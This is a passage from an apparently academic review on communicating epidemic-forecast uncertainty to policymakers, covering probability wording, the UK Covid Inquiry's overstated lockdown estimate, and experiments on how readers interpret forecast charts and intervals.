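A 49% chance of exceeding capacity means that 49% of the model runs exceeded it. That figure is the probability for the real epidemic only if the runs represent the epidemic well, and it does not account for structural uncertainty. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* tested the intensive-care forecasts on Austin's public dashboard and found that the 95% intervals contained 87% to 90% of later values. The forecasts also tended to be too high, especially at peaks, so a chance of running out of beds calculated from them would probably have been too high when officials were watching it most closely.

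The model with the best general accuracy score may not be the best one for a threshold decision. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and Rogers, 2023) used forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalisations to divide limited resources among regions, then scored each forecast by the need its allocation would have left unmet. Ranking models by these scores could give substantially different results from ranking them by the usual interval score.

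The measure also leaves out lost schooling, as models of school closure usually do, though lost schooling would probably matter more to a minister than a 15% difference in expected risk. Modellers can calculate the risk separately for deaths or other outcomes, but someone still has to decide how to weigh those outcomes against each other.

### The toolkit's workshops

Wiggins and colleagues held two workshops in February and March 2024, one with nine infectious disease modellers and one with seven decision-makers from provincial and federal agencies in Canada. The modellers received the code beforehand and could try it on their own results. They wanted to be able to extract more, such as the chance of exceeding other thresholds and the expected date. The decision-makers were most interested in the standard descriptions and the fan charts, although the fan chart is the display most likely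 to hide an excess.

The workshops gathered opinions that led to several changes in the toolkit, but they did not measure understanding. Nobody reported testing whether participants could tell a 91.5% reduction in expected risk from a 91.5% reduction in the chance of an excess, or whether the displays changed which policy they preferred. The claim that the approach "ensures that non-technical audiences can interpret the results" is therefore untested. The 2023 slides also listed decision-makers' tolerance for risk as something to examine, but the article reports no findings on it. The choice between policy A's frequent small shortages and policy B's rare large one is therefore still left to whoever is responsible for the hospitals.

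## Putting uncertainty into words and summaries

The person who has to choose between frequent small shortages and a rare large one may never see a graph of either. Much of what reaches a minister is a paragraph or two of text, which someone may have cut from a longer document. Suppose a model's 95% interval for hospital admissions on 15 January is 400 to 900, the uncertainty follows a bell curve, and hospitals can admit 800 people that day. The chance of exceeding 800 is then about 12%. An adviser could report this in any of six forms:

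| Form | Example | What a reader cannot tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 400 to 900 admissions on 15 January (95% interval) | Which possible errors the interval omits |
| Probability word | Admissions are highly unlikely to exceed 800 | Whether the chance is 2% or 20% |
| Probability word with numbers | Admissions are highly unlikely (10–20%) to exceed 800 | How large the excess could be |
| Confidence rating | Moderate confidence that hospitals will cope | How likely it is that they will not |
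| Consensus statement | The committee agrees that hospitals should cope | Whether any members had doubts, and why |
| List of omissions | The interval assumes no new variant and no change in behaviour | How much either would matter |

*Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, guidance for UK government analysts, warns that a single figure, such as a forecast of 650, looks more precise than it is, and recommends ranges wherever possible. It also advises analysts to ask how much risk the decision-maker wants to plan for, rather than use 95% intervals out of habit. The 80% interval for that forecast is about 490 to 810, and anyone who copies it without the "80%" hides a one-in-five chance that the real number will fall outside it.

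### Probability words

In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

British intelligence analysts now use a fixed scale, the probability yardstick:

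| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

A scale only helps readers who know that the writer is using it. On 21 January 2021, NERVTAG, the committee that advised the UK government on new respiratory viruses, concluded that there was a "realistic possibility" that the Alpha variant was deadlier than earlier forms of the virus. On the yardstick, that means slightly less likely than not. The next day the Prime Minister told a press conference that there was "some evidence" of higher mortality. Vallance illustrated the possible increase with 13 or 14 deaths among 1,000 infected men in their 60s, instead of 10. He stressed that the numbers were uncertain, but viewers did not learn how likely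 it was that the variant was deadlier at all. By 11 February NERVTAG had more data and had changed its wording to "likely".

Experiments confirm that people interpret these words very differently. David Budescu and colleagues tested sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on members of the public in 24 countries. Readers typically took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they underestimated "very likely" and overestimated "very unlikely". Adding the numerical range next to the phrase brought their answers closer to the official meaning.

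Where the numbers appear also matters. In a 2019 experiment with 924 people, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues used the American intelligence scale, which resembles the British one. Readers' interpretations matched the official range 32% of the time when they saw only the words, and 66% of the time when the range followed in brackets. A link to the full scale, or a box that appeared when readers pointed at the phrase, did not help much, so a key at the back of a briefing probably wouldn't either. Neither experiment tested ministers reading epidemic advice, but Kent's colleagues were professionals and still disagreed about their sentence after arguing over it.

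A probability also needs a stated time period, because the chance of exceeding capacity on 15 January differs from the chance of exceeding it at some point during the winter. The government guidance suggests giving both sides of a probability, for example an 88% chance that hospitals can admit everyone that day and a 12% chance that they cannot. Readers who see only the 88% figure may overlook the 12% chance.

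### A consensus statement and a confidence rating

In its consensus statement of 16 March 2020, SPI-M-O assessed three packages of measures in words alone. The committee thought isolating cases and their households and shielding vulnerable people was "very unlikely" to stop critical care from being overwhelmed. It was "unclear" whether adding general social distancing would bring R below 1. Also closing schools would be "likely" to control the epidemic if the measures stayed in place for a long time, and the committee advised following that strategy as soon as practical.

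The ranking and advice were clear, which is the main merit of a consensus statement, but the probabilities are harder to work out. If the committee meant "likely" as the yardstick defines it, there was a 25% to 45% chance that even the strictest package would fail. A minister who took the word to mean 90% would have seen little need for a fallback. "Unclear" is ambiguous too. It could mean that every model gave a range for R that included 1, or that some models put R safely below 1 and others well above it. In the second case, officials could have asked which assumption caused the disagreement and whether a week of data would resolve it.

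A confidence rating describes the quality of the evidence behind a probability, which the probability alone doesn't show. A 50% chance that a wave will exceed last year's could come from decades of data on a disease whose waves do so about half the time, or from experts who know almost nothing about a new virus. A government is likely to gain much from waiting for a study only in the second case.

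The CDC uses confidence ratings in its seasonal outlooks. In August 2025 it expected, with moderate confidence, that the combined winter peak in hospital admissions for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) would be similar to the previous season's. A hospital manager could reasonably start from last winter's staffing plan. But the rating does not give the probability of a worse peak or how much worse it might be, so the manager cannot use it to decide how many extra nurses to keep on call.

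Readers easily confuse the likelihood and confidence scales when one sentence uses both. "We have low confidence that a large wave is likely" could mean that a large wave is improbable, or that it is probable but the evidence is thin. For this reason, American intelligence standards forbid analysts to combine the two in the same sentence. Using two sentences avoids the problem: "A large wave is likely (55–75%). We have low confidence in this estimate because it rests on two weeks of data from one city."

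### Uncertainty that nobody can calculate

Silva and colleagues want modellers to state what an interval leaves out, such as errors in the model's equations. When a decision is controversial, they also want modellers to list conclusions the results cannot support. For a model that covers only infections and hospital care, the list could include "These results do not show whether closing schools does more good than harm."

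Advisers disagree about whether to quantify what the model omits. The economist Charles Manski has criticised American officials for publishing forecasts without any measure of uncertainty, and wants them to report ranges. Recht (2026), in *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, replies that only a couple of the sources of uncertainty on Manski's own list can be quantified. The probability attached to an interval depends on modelling decisions that nobody can verify, and modellers cannot calculate a second interval for their doubts about the first. Recht also doubts that intervals change policy decisions, and thinks people would rather know what to do if the forecast turns out wrong.

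Recht's objection is strong for a projection months ahead, which depends on a scenario that may never happen. It is weaker for a weekly forecast of admissions, because modellers can measure the coverage of past intervals and widen later ones, as IHME did. Intervals also matter more for hospital beds than for Recht's example of economic growth, since a hospital would arrange different amounts of staff and equipment for an upper limit of 900 admissions than for one of 1,500. A summary can include both an interval and the plan Recht demands in case the forecast fails.

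When a model cannot supply a range, experts can give one based on their own judgement. This is useful because somebody planning hospital beds needs a number, and will invent one if the experts decline. But experts' ranges tend to be too narrow. In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, to make four predictions about the pandemic up to the end of that year. For each prediction, the experts gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the outcome. Three of an expert's four ranges should have contained it, but on average only 1.8 did. Members of the public did worse, so the result is a reason to widen experts' ranges rather than ignore them. A range based on judgement also needs a label, because readers cannot tell from "400 to 1,500" alone whether it came from model runs or expert opinion.

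The government guidance takes a middle position. If analysts have quantified most of the uncertainty, they should present the interval first. If large uncertainties remain outside the interval, they should not present it as a final result. It may be better to give no numbers if they have quantified very little. That last advice suits a scientific paper better than an emergency, because planners in an emergency cannot wait for a number.

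Admitting ignorance is most useful when new evidence is on its way. In early December 2021, for example, an adviser could have written that Omicron's severity was unknown but that an estimate was likely within weeks. Readers may take "we do not know" on its own as reassurance. Something close to this happened in early 2020, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's account, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). Scientists were unsure whether people without symptoms could pass on the virus, and governments that did not assume asymptomatic transmission failed to appreciate how far the virus was spreading undetected.

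What to report about uncertainty depends on what the policymaker has to do. A policymaker who must order equipment today needs a range, even if it is based on judgment and labelled as such, while one who can wait needs to know what is unknown and when that will change. A confidence rating can accompany either kind of information but is a poor substitute for it.

### How retelling changes a result

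Modellers seldom write the sentence that a minister or a newspaper reader sees. An official turns their report into a briefing, a colleague turns the briefing into a summary, and a journalist turns the summary into a headline. This retelling of a model result by people who did not produce it is called re-translation. The government guidance calls the resulting errors "message distortion" and says that retellings tend to keep the central number and omit the uncertainty.

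An editor who is short of space will cut a condition that appears three paragraphs after a number, because the number makes sense without it. Caveats such as intervals are safer in the same sentence as the result, where removing them takes a deliberate edit, than in a footnote that can be lost by accident. The guidance cites evidence that summaries distort the original less when they reuse its phrases than when they paraphrase it, so modellers have reason to write sentences that others can quote in full.

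The first public summary seems especially important. Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 British university press releases on health research with the journal articles behind them and the news stories that followed. When a release contained an exaggerated causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The study could not show that the releases caused the exaggeration, because press officers and reporters may each have been tempted to exaggerate the same findings. Still, the difference is large enough that press officers cannot safely leave accuracy to reporters.

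### "Modelling has established"

On 20 November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on political decision-making. According to its executive summary, modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the actual one, would have cut first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000.

The figure came from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The researchers fitted a model to deaths, hospital records, tests and antibody surveys in the seven health regions of England, then changed the date of the lockdown in the model. They wrote that locking down a week earlier "could have reduced" deaths up to 1 July 2020 from an estimated 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400).

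Subtracting those limits from 48,600 gives between 10,200 and 32,700 lives saved, or 21% to 67% of the deaths. This range is only a rough guide, because the 48,600 is itself an estimate. Knock and colleagues' interval for the first-wave death rate implies a total of roughly 43,000 to 56,000 deaths. A proper interval for the lives saved would require comparing the two lockdown dates within each run of the model.

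The percentage reduction in deaths is less stable than the number of lives saved. In a first version of the analysis, *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (2020), the same team estimated that deaths would have fallen from 36,700 to 15,700. That is a saving of 21,000 lives, close to the later figure, but a reduction of 57%. A different model, in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, gave about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June if both voluntary and compulsory measures had started a week earlier. All three estimates support the view that acting sooner would have saved many thousands of lives, but none establishes how many.

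The main body of the Inquiry's report stayed close to the paper. It said researchers had "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented 23,000 deaths. The executive summary changed "estimated" to "established" and "could" to "would". It was much more careful about a claim with no number attached, that stricter measures before 16 March might have shortened the lockdown or "conceivably" made it unnecessary. Perhaps the writers assumed that a figure from a model needs less qualification than a judgement, but it needs at least as much.

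The Inquiry also published a shorter version, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, which uses the phrase "Modelling shows" and gives no interval. The Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, used the softer phrase "the evidence suggests" in her statement accompanying the *Module 2 Report*, but kept the 48%. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* described the report as finding that the week's delay "led to 23,000 more deaths". Retelling does not always add certainty. The headline of The Irish Times' *UK Covid inquiry* (2025) said an earlier lockdown "may have saved" 23,000 lives, though it omitted the range of about 10,000 to 33,000.

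### The regulator's objections

In February 2026 Humpherson, the head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote to the Inquiry about the sentence (*Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, 2026). His first objection was that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated confidence in the 48% figure and could mislead the public. He did not question the Inquiry's conclusions about when the government should have acted.

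His second objection concerned what the model had compared. Neil Ferguson, one of the paper's senior authors, confirmed to the regulator that the model had brought forward by a week both the lockdown of 23 March and the voluntary measures the government had announced on 16 March. The executive summary, however, credited the whole saving to the lockdown.

The estimated benefit of an earlier lockdown depends on whether the voluntary measures before it also start earlier. Suppose, as an invented example, that daily infections quadruple each week without measures and double each week under voluntary ones. If there are 100 infections a day on 9 March, there are 400 on the 16th, when voluntary measures begin, and 800 on the 23rd, when lockdown begins. If only lockdown moves to the 16th, it starts at 400 infections a day instead of 800. If both move a week earlier, voluntary measures start on the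 9th and lockdown starts on the 16th at 200 a day. If later deaths are proportional to daily infections at the start of lockdown, the first change prevents 50% of them and the second 75%.

In Knock and colleagues' model, an earlier lockdown alone would therefore probably have prevented fewer than 23,000 deaths. The distinction is important for a future government choosing between advising people to stay apart and ordering them to. It is also important for the Inquiry's suggestion that earlier measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary, because the 23,000 figure does not separate the effect of those measures from the effect of the lockdown.

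The Inquiry's secretary replied the same month in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He accepted that "established" was too definitive and had been introduced while the Inquiry was condensing 800 pages. He pointed to the better wording in the main report and added that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model. That is a fair defence of the finding, which would hold even if the saving were at the bottom of the range.

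He conceded less on the second objection. He wrote that the paper had not made clear that it moved the voluntary measures too, and that Ferguson's later confirmation "does not change the position", since the main report explained that models rest on assumptions. He was right that the paper was unclear, as Humpherson had acknowledged. But a reader cannot tell from a general warning about assumptions which policy the model tested. The main report's "could have" does not solve this either, because the report still attributes the saving to locking down a week earlier.

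Connah promised stronger checks on statistics in future summaries but did not offer to rewrite the sentence. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry now mentions the exchange of letters beside the report on its *Inquiry Module Reports* page, but someone who opens a saved copy of the summary is unlikely to see that note.

A corrected version need not be much longer than the original:

> One model estimates that about 25,600 people in England would have died in the first wave (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400), rather than about 48,600, if the voluntary measures of 16 March 2020 and the lockdown of 23 March had both come a week earlier.

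This summary gives the two totals rather than the difference between them because the paper reports an interval only for the total. If there is room, a second sentence could add that the estimate assumes people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier, when far fewer had died, and that it does not cover later waves. Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought its autumn restrictions forward.

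### A checklist for a summary that others will shorten

- Describe the scenario in the same sentence as the result, including every policy that changed and the date it changed.
- Put the interval directly after the number, with its probability, and check that it belongs to that number and not to a related one.
- Write "one model estimates" if there was one model. Keep "shows" and "established" for things that somebody observed.
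- Follow any probability word with its range in brackets, and give the period it covers.
- Name the one or two omissions most likely to change the decision, and say which way each would push the result.
- Include a conclusion that readers might draw but should not.
- Write the 25-word version yourself, before someone else has to.
- Ask to see the next document that uses the result, and compare its verbs with yours.

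## Experiments on how readers interpret uncertain forecasts

A careful summary or chart helps only if readers understand it, and modellers can't tell from their own work whether readers do. Psychologists and visualization researchers test this by showing people forecasts and asking them questions. Most participants have been members of the American public, and the questions have often measured something other than understanding.

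### What an experiment can measure

Take a chart of the earlier forecast for 15 January, with a 95% interval of 400 to 900 hospital admissions and room for 800. An experimenter could test the chart in many ways:

| Measure | Example | Is there a right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reading | What is the top of the interval? | Yes, 900 |
| Understanding of the uncertainty | How likely are admissions to exceed 800? | Yes, about 12% |
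| Recall | What was the interval on the chart you saw an hour ago? | Yes |
| Speed | Time taken to answer | No, and a quick answer may be wrong |
| Perceived risk | How worried are you about a shortage of beds? | No |
| Trust | How trustworthy is this forecast, from 0 to 100? | No |
| Preference | Which of these two charts do you like better? | No |
| Quality of decision | Would you open an extra ward? | Only if the question gives the costs |

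If opening a ward costs £10,000 and would prevent a shortage costing £100,000, it is worth opening when the chance of a shortage is above 10%. When the forecast chance is above that threshold, a reader who wrongly thinks it is 50% will still make the right decision, so experimenters have to vary the costs to learn what probability the reader had in mind.

People may prefer a chart because it is familiar or tidy, or because it leaves out something awkward. In the first experiment in *Striking a Balance*, 695 people saw forecasts of COVID-19 deaths without being told the disease. Some saw only a line for the average forecast, which was easier to understand because it left out the uncertainty. They rated it about half a point more understandable, on a seven-point scale, than others rated a chart of all the forecasts. But when they gave a range for deaths four weeks later, the odds that it contained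 the actual number were about 80% lower than for those who saw all the forecasts.

Readers can think they have interpreted a chart correctly when they haven't. Karagappa and colleagues tested five ways of drawing an interval with 94 people from varied backgrounds, and those who found a chart less cluttered also tended to think they had done better with it.

### Proposals for testing epidemic charts

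Earlier studies of epidemic charts for policymakers mostly relied on interviews and surveys. Hadley, Holliman and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing epidemiological models for policy*, call for experiments as well. They suggest using software to check a chart's contrast and crowding, and whether its most important part draws the eye. They would also measure readers' response time, recall, opinions and understanding shown in writing. They list adoption too, meaning whether a format becomes the usual choice, but warn that scientific advice often doesn't directly aim to change what people do. Adoption is also weak evidence that readers understand a format, since fan charts became standard despite hiding epidemic peaks.

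Experiments with readers distinguish a crowded design from a difficult concept. A chart with a logarithmic axis can be tidy and still confuse a reader who has never used one. Software could approve that chart, so only a test with readers would reveal the problem.

One study proposed as an example would recruit public health policymakers who use modelling or want to start. Participants would see a series of charts, sometimes in pairs that differ in one feature, such as colour or grouping. They would rate how well they understood each chart, choose the one they found easier, and write down what they had learned as if briefing a colleague. The researchers would score these summaries for accuracy and completeness. A second study could compare static charts with interactive ones and videos.

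Hadley and colleagues describe a hypothetical experiment in which participants write briefings about pairs of charts, but report no results from it. The written briefing is the best part of the design because it tests what officials have to do with a chart and would show which caveats they keep when they first describe the forecast to someone else. Using pairs is riskier because, if both charts show the same forecast, participants can use what they learned from the first when they write about the second. The researchers would need to use different data or have separate groups write about each chart. They would also need to decide beforehand what a correct briefing contains.

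### Charts and perceived risk in late 2020

*Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that tested whether COVID-19 charts changed how much risk people thought they faced. The experiments ran online in the United States in October and December 2020, with 2,549 participants in total. The charts showed deaths and came from the forecast hub that supplied the CDC's website.

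In October, 1,200 Californians answered questions about themselves, a healthy 22-year-old and a healthy 78-year-old. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often each person would meet someone infectious in the next two weeks, how likely each was to catch the virus in that time, how severe their symptoms would be if they did, and how likely they would be to need hospital care. Participants then looked at one chart for at least a minute and a half and answered again.

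There were 16 charts, with about 75 people assigned to each. They combined eight ways of showing the forecast with two vertical axes, one for weekly deaths and one for the cumulative total. The December experiment repeated some of the charts in California and New York and added three new ones in California. These were the average changes in perceived risk:

| Forecast shown | October, California | December, California |
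|---|---|---|
| All 35 models | +0.14 | Not tested |
| Six models | +0.13 | +0.41 |
| No forecast, only past deaths | +0.13 | +0.21 |
| Three models spanning the 50% interval | +0.09 | Not tested |
| Three models spanning the 95% interval | +0.09 | Not tested |
| 95% interval | +0.09 | +0.19 (without a central line) |
| Average forecast only | +0.03 | Not tested |
| 50% interval | +0.03 | +0.26 |
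| Blurred band | Not tested | +0.24 |
| Blurred band with a central line | Not tested | +0.23 |

Averaged over both axes, the changes in October were therefore at most about 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, less than a tenth of the ratings' standard deviation. The axis made more difference. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated a rise of 0.34 points for cumulative charts (95% interval 0.21 to 0.46) and found no clear change for weekly ones.

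In October, weekly deaths in California were falling, while a cumulative total can never fall. The first experiment therefore could not separate the effect of the type of axis from that of the line's direction, so the team ran a second. By December both lines were rising steeply in California, and the weekly charts now raised perceived risk too, by 0.22 points. In New York, where both lines were flatter, the cumulative charts raised it by 0.17 points and the weekly charts did not change it. Padilla and colleagues concluded that the steepness of the line probably explained the October result. This explanation fits the difference between the states, but it fits less well within New York, where the weekly line was steeper than the cumulative one. However, the difference between the two effects in New York was not statistically clear.

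In October, the 50% interval on weekly charts lowered perceived risk by 0.22 points, possibly because readers took a narrow band around a falling line to mean that the fall was certain. In December, the interval raised perceived risk slightly more than a chart with no forecast did, so any reassuring effect depends on whether the epidemic is growing or shrinking.

The evidence for showing six or more models is also mixed. In October, charts with that many models raised perceived risk no more than a chart of past deaths alone. In December, a chart with six models had about twice the effect of the other charts, but a modelling specialist on the team had picked those models because they made few assumptions. The experiment therefore can't show whether readers were reacting to the number of lines or to what those particular models predicted.

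The main weakness is that none of the twelve questions had a correct answer or tested whether people understood the chart. A rise in perceived risk might therefore have made people's beliefs more accurate or less. The researchers advise communicators to choose a chart based on the public response they want, and note that cumulative axes raise perceived risk most reliably. This is doubtful advice for a government, because a cumulative line would also keep people worried as an epidemic ended.

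Other researchers have found the opposite, with weekly counts making the risk seem greater than cumulative ones. Whether the line was rising or falling mattered a lot in 2020, so two experiments run in different months could easily produce different results about which axis alarms people more.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

Experiments on logarithmic axes have also produced conflicting results, partly because they measured different things. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, researchers showed Americans COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. About 84% of the linear group correctly answered a basic question about which week had more deaths, compared with about 41% of the logarithmic group. The linear group was also more worried about the epidemic and better at predicting its later course.

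*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports the reverse for prediction, with people predicting exponential growth more accurately on a logarithmic axis than on a linear one, at least at growth rates of around 31%. The axis range did not affect their answers. Readers only have to extend a straight line on a logarithmic axis, whereas on a linear axis they have to imagine a curve that keeps getting steeper, and people usually underestimate how fast it will rise.

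These findings are compatible if linear axes are better for reading amounts and logarithmic axes for judging growth. The logarithmic axis's advantage for prediction probably depends on the growth rate staying constant, which rarely happens once people start to react.

The effect on policy views is less certain. The American study found that the type of axis changed which policies people preferred, but *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement* found no effect on support for that policy. People can misread a chart without changing their opinion of a lockdown, because they have many other reasons to support or oppose one. These studies tested past counts or simple growth curves without uncertainty intervals, so they do not show how a logarithmic axis affects how people read a fan chart.

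### Misread intervals and the hurricane cone

Many people, including published researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine, misread intervals, partly because the definitions are technical. Some 95% intervals are confidence intervals, which come from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Unlike a credible interval, a particular 95% confidence interval does not have a 95% probability of containing the true value. Journalists and officials seldom know which kind they have, but the distinction rarely changes a decision about hospital beds.

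Mistaking the edge of an interval for a limit on what can happen is more serious. In the first experiment by Zou and colleagues, 440 Americans chose one of two points as the realistic upper limit of a set of climate forecasts. Those who saw an interval were much more likely to choose the lower point than those who saw each forecast as a line. People seemed to assume that outcomes could not go beyond the most extreme value shown. Someone who reads a 95% interval for hospital admissions this way will not plan for the 2.5% of outcomes above it.

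The same experiment tested whether people could recognise how the forecasts were distributed. When the forecasts were evenly spread, people who saw 22 lines were about 64 percentage points more likely to choose the right answer than people who saw a 50% and a 95% interval. This probably overstates the advantage of lines, because the answer options were also drawn as lines. When the options showed dots for a single year instead, the differences were generally smaller. Lines also helped people recognise a bell-shaped distribution, although the researchers had expected intervals to work equally well.

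The best-known misreading is of the cone that the US National Hurricane Center draws around a storm's predicted path. The cone starts at the storm's present position and widens over the next five days, marking where the storm's centre will go with a probability of about two-thirds. Many people think it shows the storm growing larger and stronger, and some still think so after training. People who see a set of possible paths instead do not make this mistake.

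A fan chart widens in the same way, but the risk experiments in 2020 provide little sign that readers mistake the spreading bands for a growing epidemic. Charts with a 95% interval raised perceived risk no more than charts without a forecast, and the 50% interval on a weekly chart lowered perceived risk. But the researchers did not ask people what they thought the widening meant, and a chart with deaths on its vertical axis is harder to misread than a shape on a map.

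### Several forecasts on one chart

Plotting forecasts as separate lines avoids some misreadings of intervals, but readers then have to combine the forecasts themselves. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 500 people each, in which many readers averaged the lines while others picked one. Some relied on incidental features of the chart, such as where two lines crossed. Averaging is sensible if the models differ only slightly, but if they disagree widely, it can give a number that is unlikely under every model.

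*Striking a Balance* found a modest benefit from showing fewer forecasts. Compared with a chart of all 24 to 44 forecasts, a chart of about eight representative ones reduced the error in people's predictions of deaths by 16% in the first experiment and 11% in the second. People were also less surprised by the actual outcome, by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The first comparison was unreliable because the researchers tested the eight-forecast chart seven weeks after the others, on a younger group. The second experiment, with 389 people, tested the charts together. Its improvement in accuracy was barely statistically significant, but the reduction in surprise was clearer. Both experiments used the same five forecast dates, so the result may depend on how those forecasts happened to turn out.

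Another design in the second experiment joined clusters of forecasts with straight lines. People who saw it were more likely to give a range that contained the actual number of deaths. But their ranges were also about a quarter wider, and a wider range is more likely to contain the actual number, so this measure can be misleading.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how readers treat outliers. In *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts* (2025), Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff asked 309 Americans to advise friends on whether to send an unvaccinated child back to school. The friends would keep the child at home if they expected more than 300 new cases per 100,000 people. Some participants saw ten separate COVID-19 forecasts, some saw an ensemble of them, and some saw both. Participants understood all the displays well, but those who saw only the ten forecasts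 responded differently from those who saw only the ensemble, apparently because of the outliers, which were all unusually high. Among participants who saw both displays, the order made little difference.

*More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) also found that people gave the worst forecast more weight than the best one, but only when the forecasts were evenly spread. If most forecasts clustered near one end, people might dismiss the one that stood apart. The two studies used different tasks and displays, which may explain the disagreement. Parents deciding about school also have more reason for caution than people making an abstract choice. A government could make a mistake by either overweighting or dismissing an outlying model, which may have a coding error or may be the only one to include a new variant. A note explaining why that model differs would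 help more than any choice of line in the chart.

The American school experiment also implies that if a web page shows the ensemble and puts the separate forecasts behind a link, readers who click will come away with a different impression from the many who don't. The experiment's weaknesses are that the decision was hypothetical and that only 309 of the 571 people who opened the survey finished it.

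### Trust when uncertainty is stated

Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make the public trust them less. The most direct test of this fear is a set of five experiments, with 5,780 participants in total, that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020. Participants saw figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements that a figure might be higher or lower, while numerical ranges had little effect on trust.

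These results support reporting a number with an interval rather than a vague warning. But the numbers described present or past facts, which people can accept as imperfect measurements, whereas readers of a forecast later find out whether it was right. No participant in these experiments saw a forecast fail.

*The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding intervals to weather forecasts led people to take better precautions without reducing their trust. The only measure of trust was whether people said they would use the same type of forecast again.

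In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) asked 1,299 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, the trustworthiness of charts of predicted COVID-19 deaths. In the first two experiments, each person saw 16 versions of the chart, with between one and 15 lines or a 95% interval. Trust rose with the number of lines and levelled off at six to nine, but the most trusted charts were simple ones, such as a single line or a 95% interval. People who saw the 95% interval were the most likely to predict the wrong direction for deaths over the next two weeks. The evidence on these predictions is thin, because every chart in those experiments showed forecasts from the same date, so there was only one outcome to predict.

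The third experiment showed participants the same picture of an interval, labeled for some as a 99% or 95% interval and for others as a 50% or 25% interval. With a 25% label, the picture describes a much less certain forecast, but trust stayed high. Participants may have ignored the label, or they may have trusted the forecasters for admitting how little they knew. The researchers let participants decide what "trustworthy" meant, so a single rating cannot distinguish between these explanations.

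More detail can also reduce trust. *Vistrust* (2023) found that complex charts of COVID-19 and crop disease could lower trust and make people judge more by feeling. In *Striking a Balance*, though, people had similar trust in most of the designs. The design with joined clusters scored about a third of a point lower on a seven-point trustworthiness scale, even though people using it gave more successful ranges.

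During the largest COVID-19 waves, most of the 95% intervals in American case forecasts missed the reported number of cases, so a reader who fully trusted them was worse off than a sceptic. Instead of treating high trust as a success, experiments would do better to show people a forecaster's past record and check whether their trust rises and falls with it.

### How far the findings apply to officials

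Almost all these participants were members of the public who looked at a chart alone for a few minutes with nothing at stake. Officials see similar charts every week, can question the modeller, and must defend their decisions. Hadley and colleagues regard using the same format each week as a kind of training, which a one-off experiment cannot reproduce.

Policymakers probably make the same basic misreadings as the participants in these experiments. Trained researchers misinterpret intervals, and training did not eliminate misreading of the hurricane cone, so working in government is unlikely to stop someone from mistaking the top of a 95% interval for a maximum. Officials may have less trouble than participants reading amounts from a logarithmic axis, because those who use one regularly can learn to read it.

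The results on perceived risk are the least transferable to policymakers. People in 2020 rated their own chances of infection and those of two imaginary adults, whereas a minister has to judge whether hospitals will cope. A 0.14-point change in those ratings is almost no evidence of how a forecast would affect the minister's judgment.

Experience may also change how people weigh disagreement. Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff cite research in which less experienced people followed their advisers' consensus, while more experienced people gave more weight to extreme opinions. They also cite a study of flood forecasting in which experts who saw the separate forecasts were more inclined to wait before ordering an evacuation. An official could therefore take an outlier that frightens a parent as a sign that the evidence is still too uncertain to act on.

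The second experiment by Karagappa and colleagues came closest to testing an official audience, with 31 participants from local health authorities, medicine and neuroscience. They estimated probabilities somewhat better when circles of decreasing size showed the interval than when a blurred band did, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Each person tried all three designs, which gives a small sample more statistical power. If each person saw only one chart, detecting an increase from 60% to 80% in correct answers would take about 80 people per chart, or 160 to compare two charts. Few governments have that many officials who use epidemic models and have time to take part.

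## What policymakers understood and asked for

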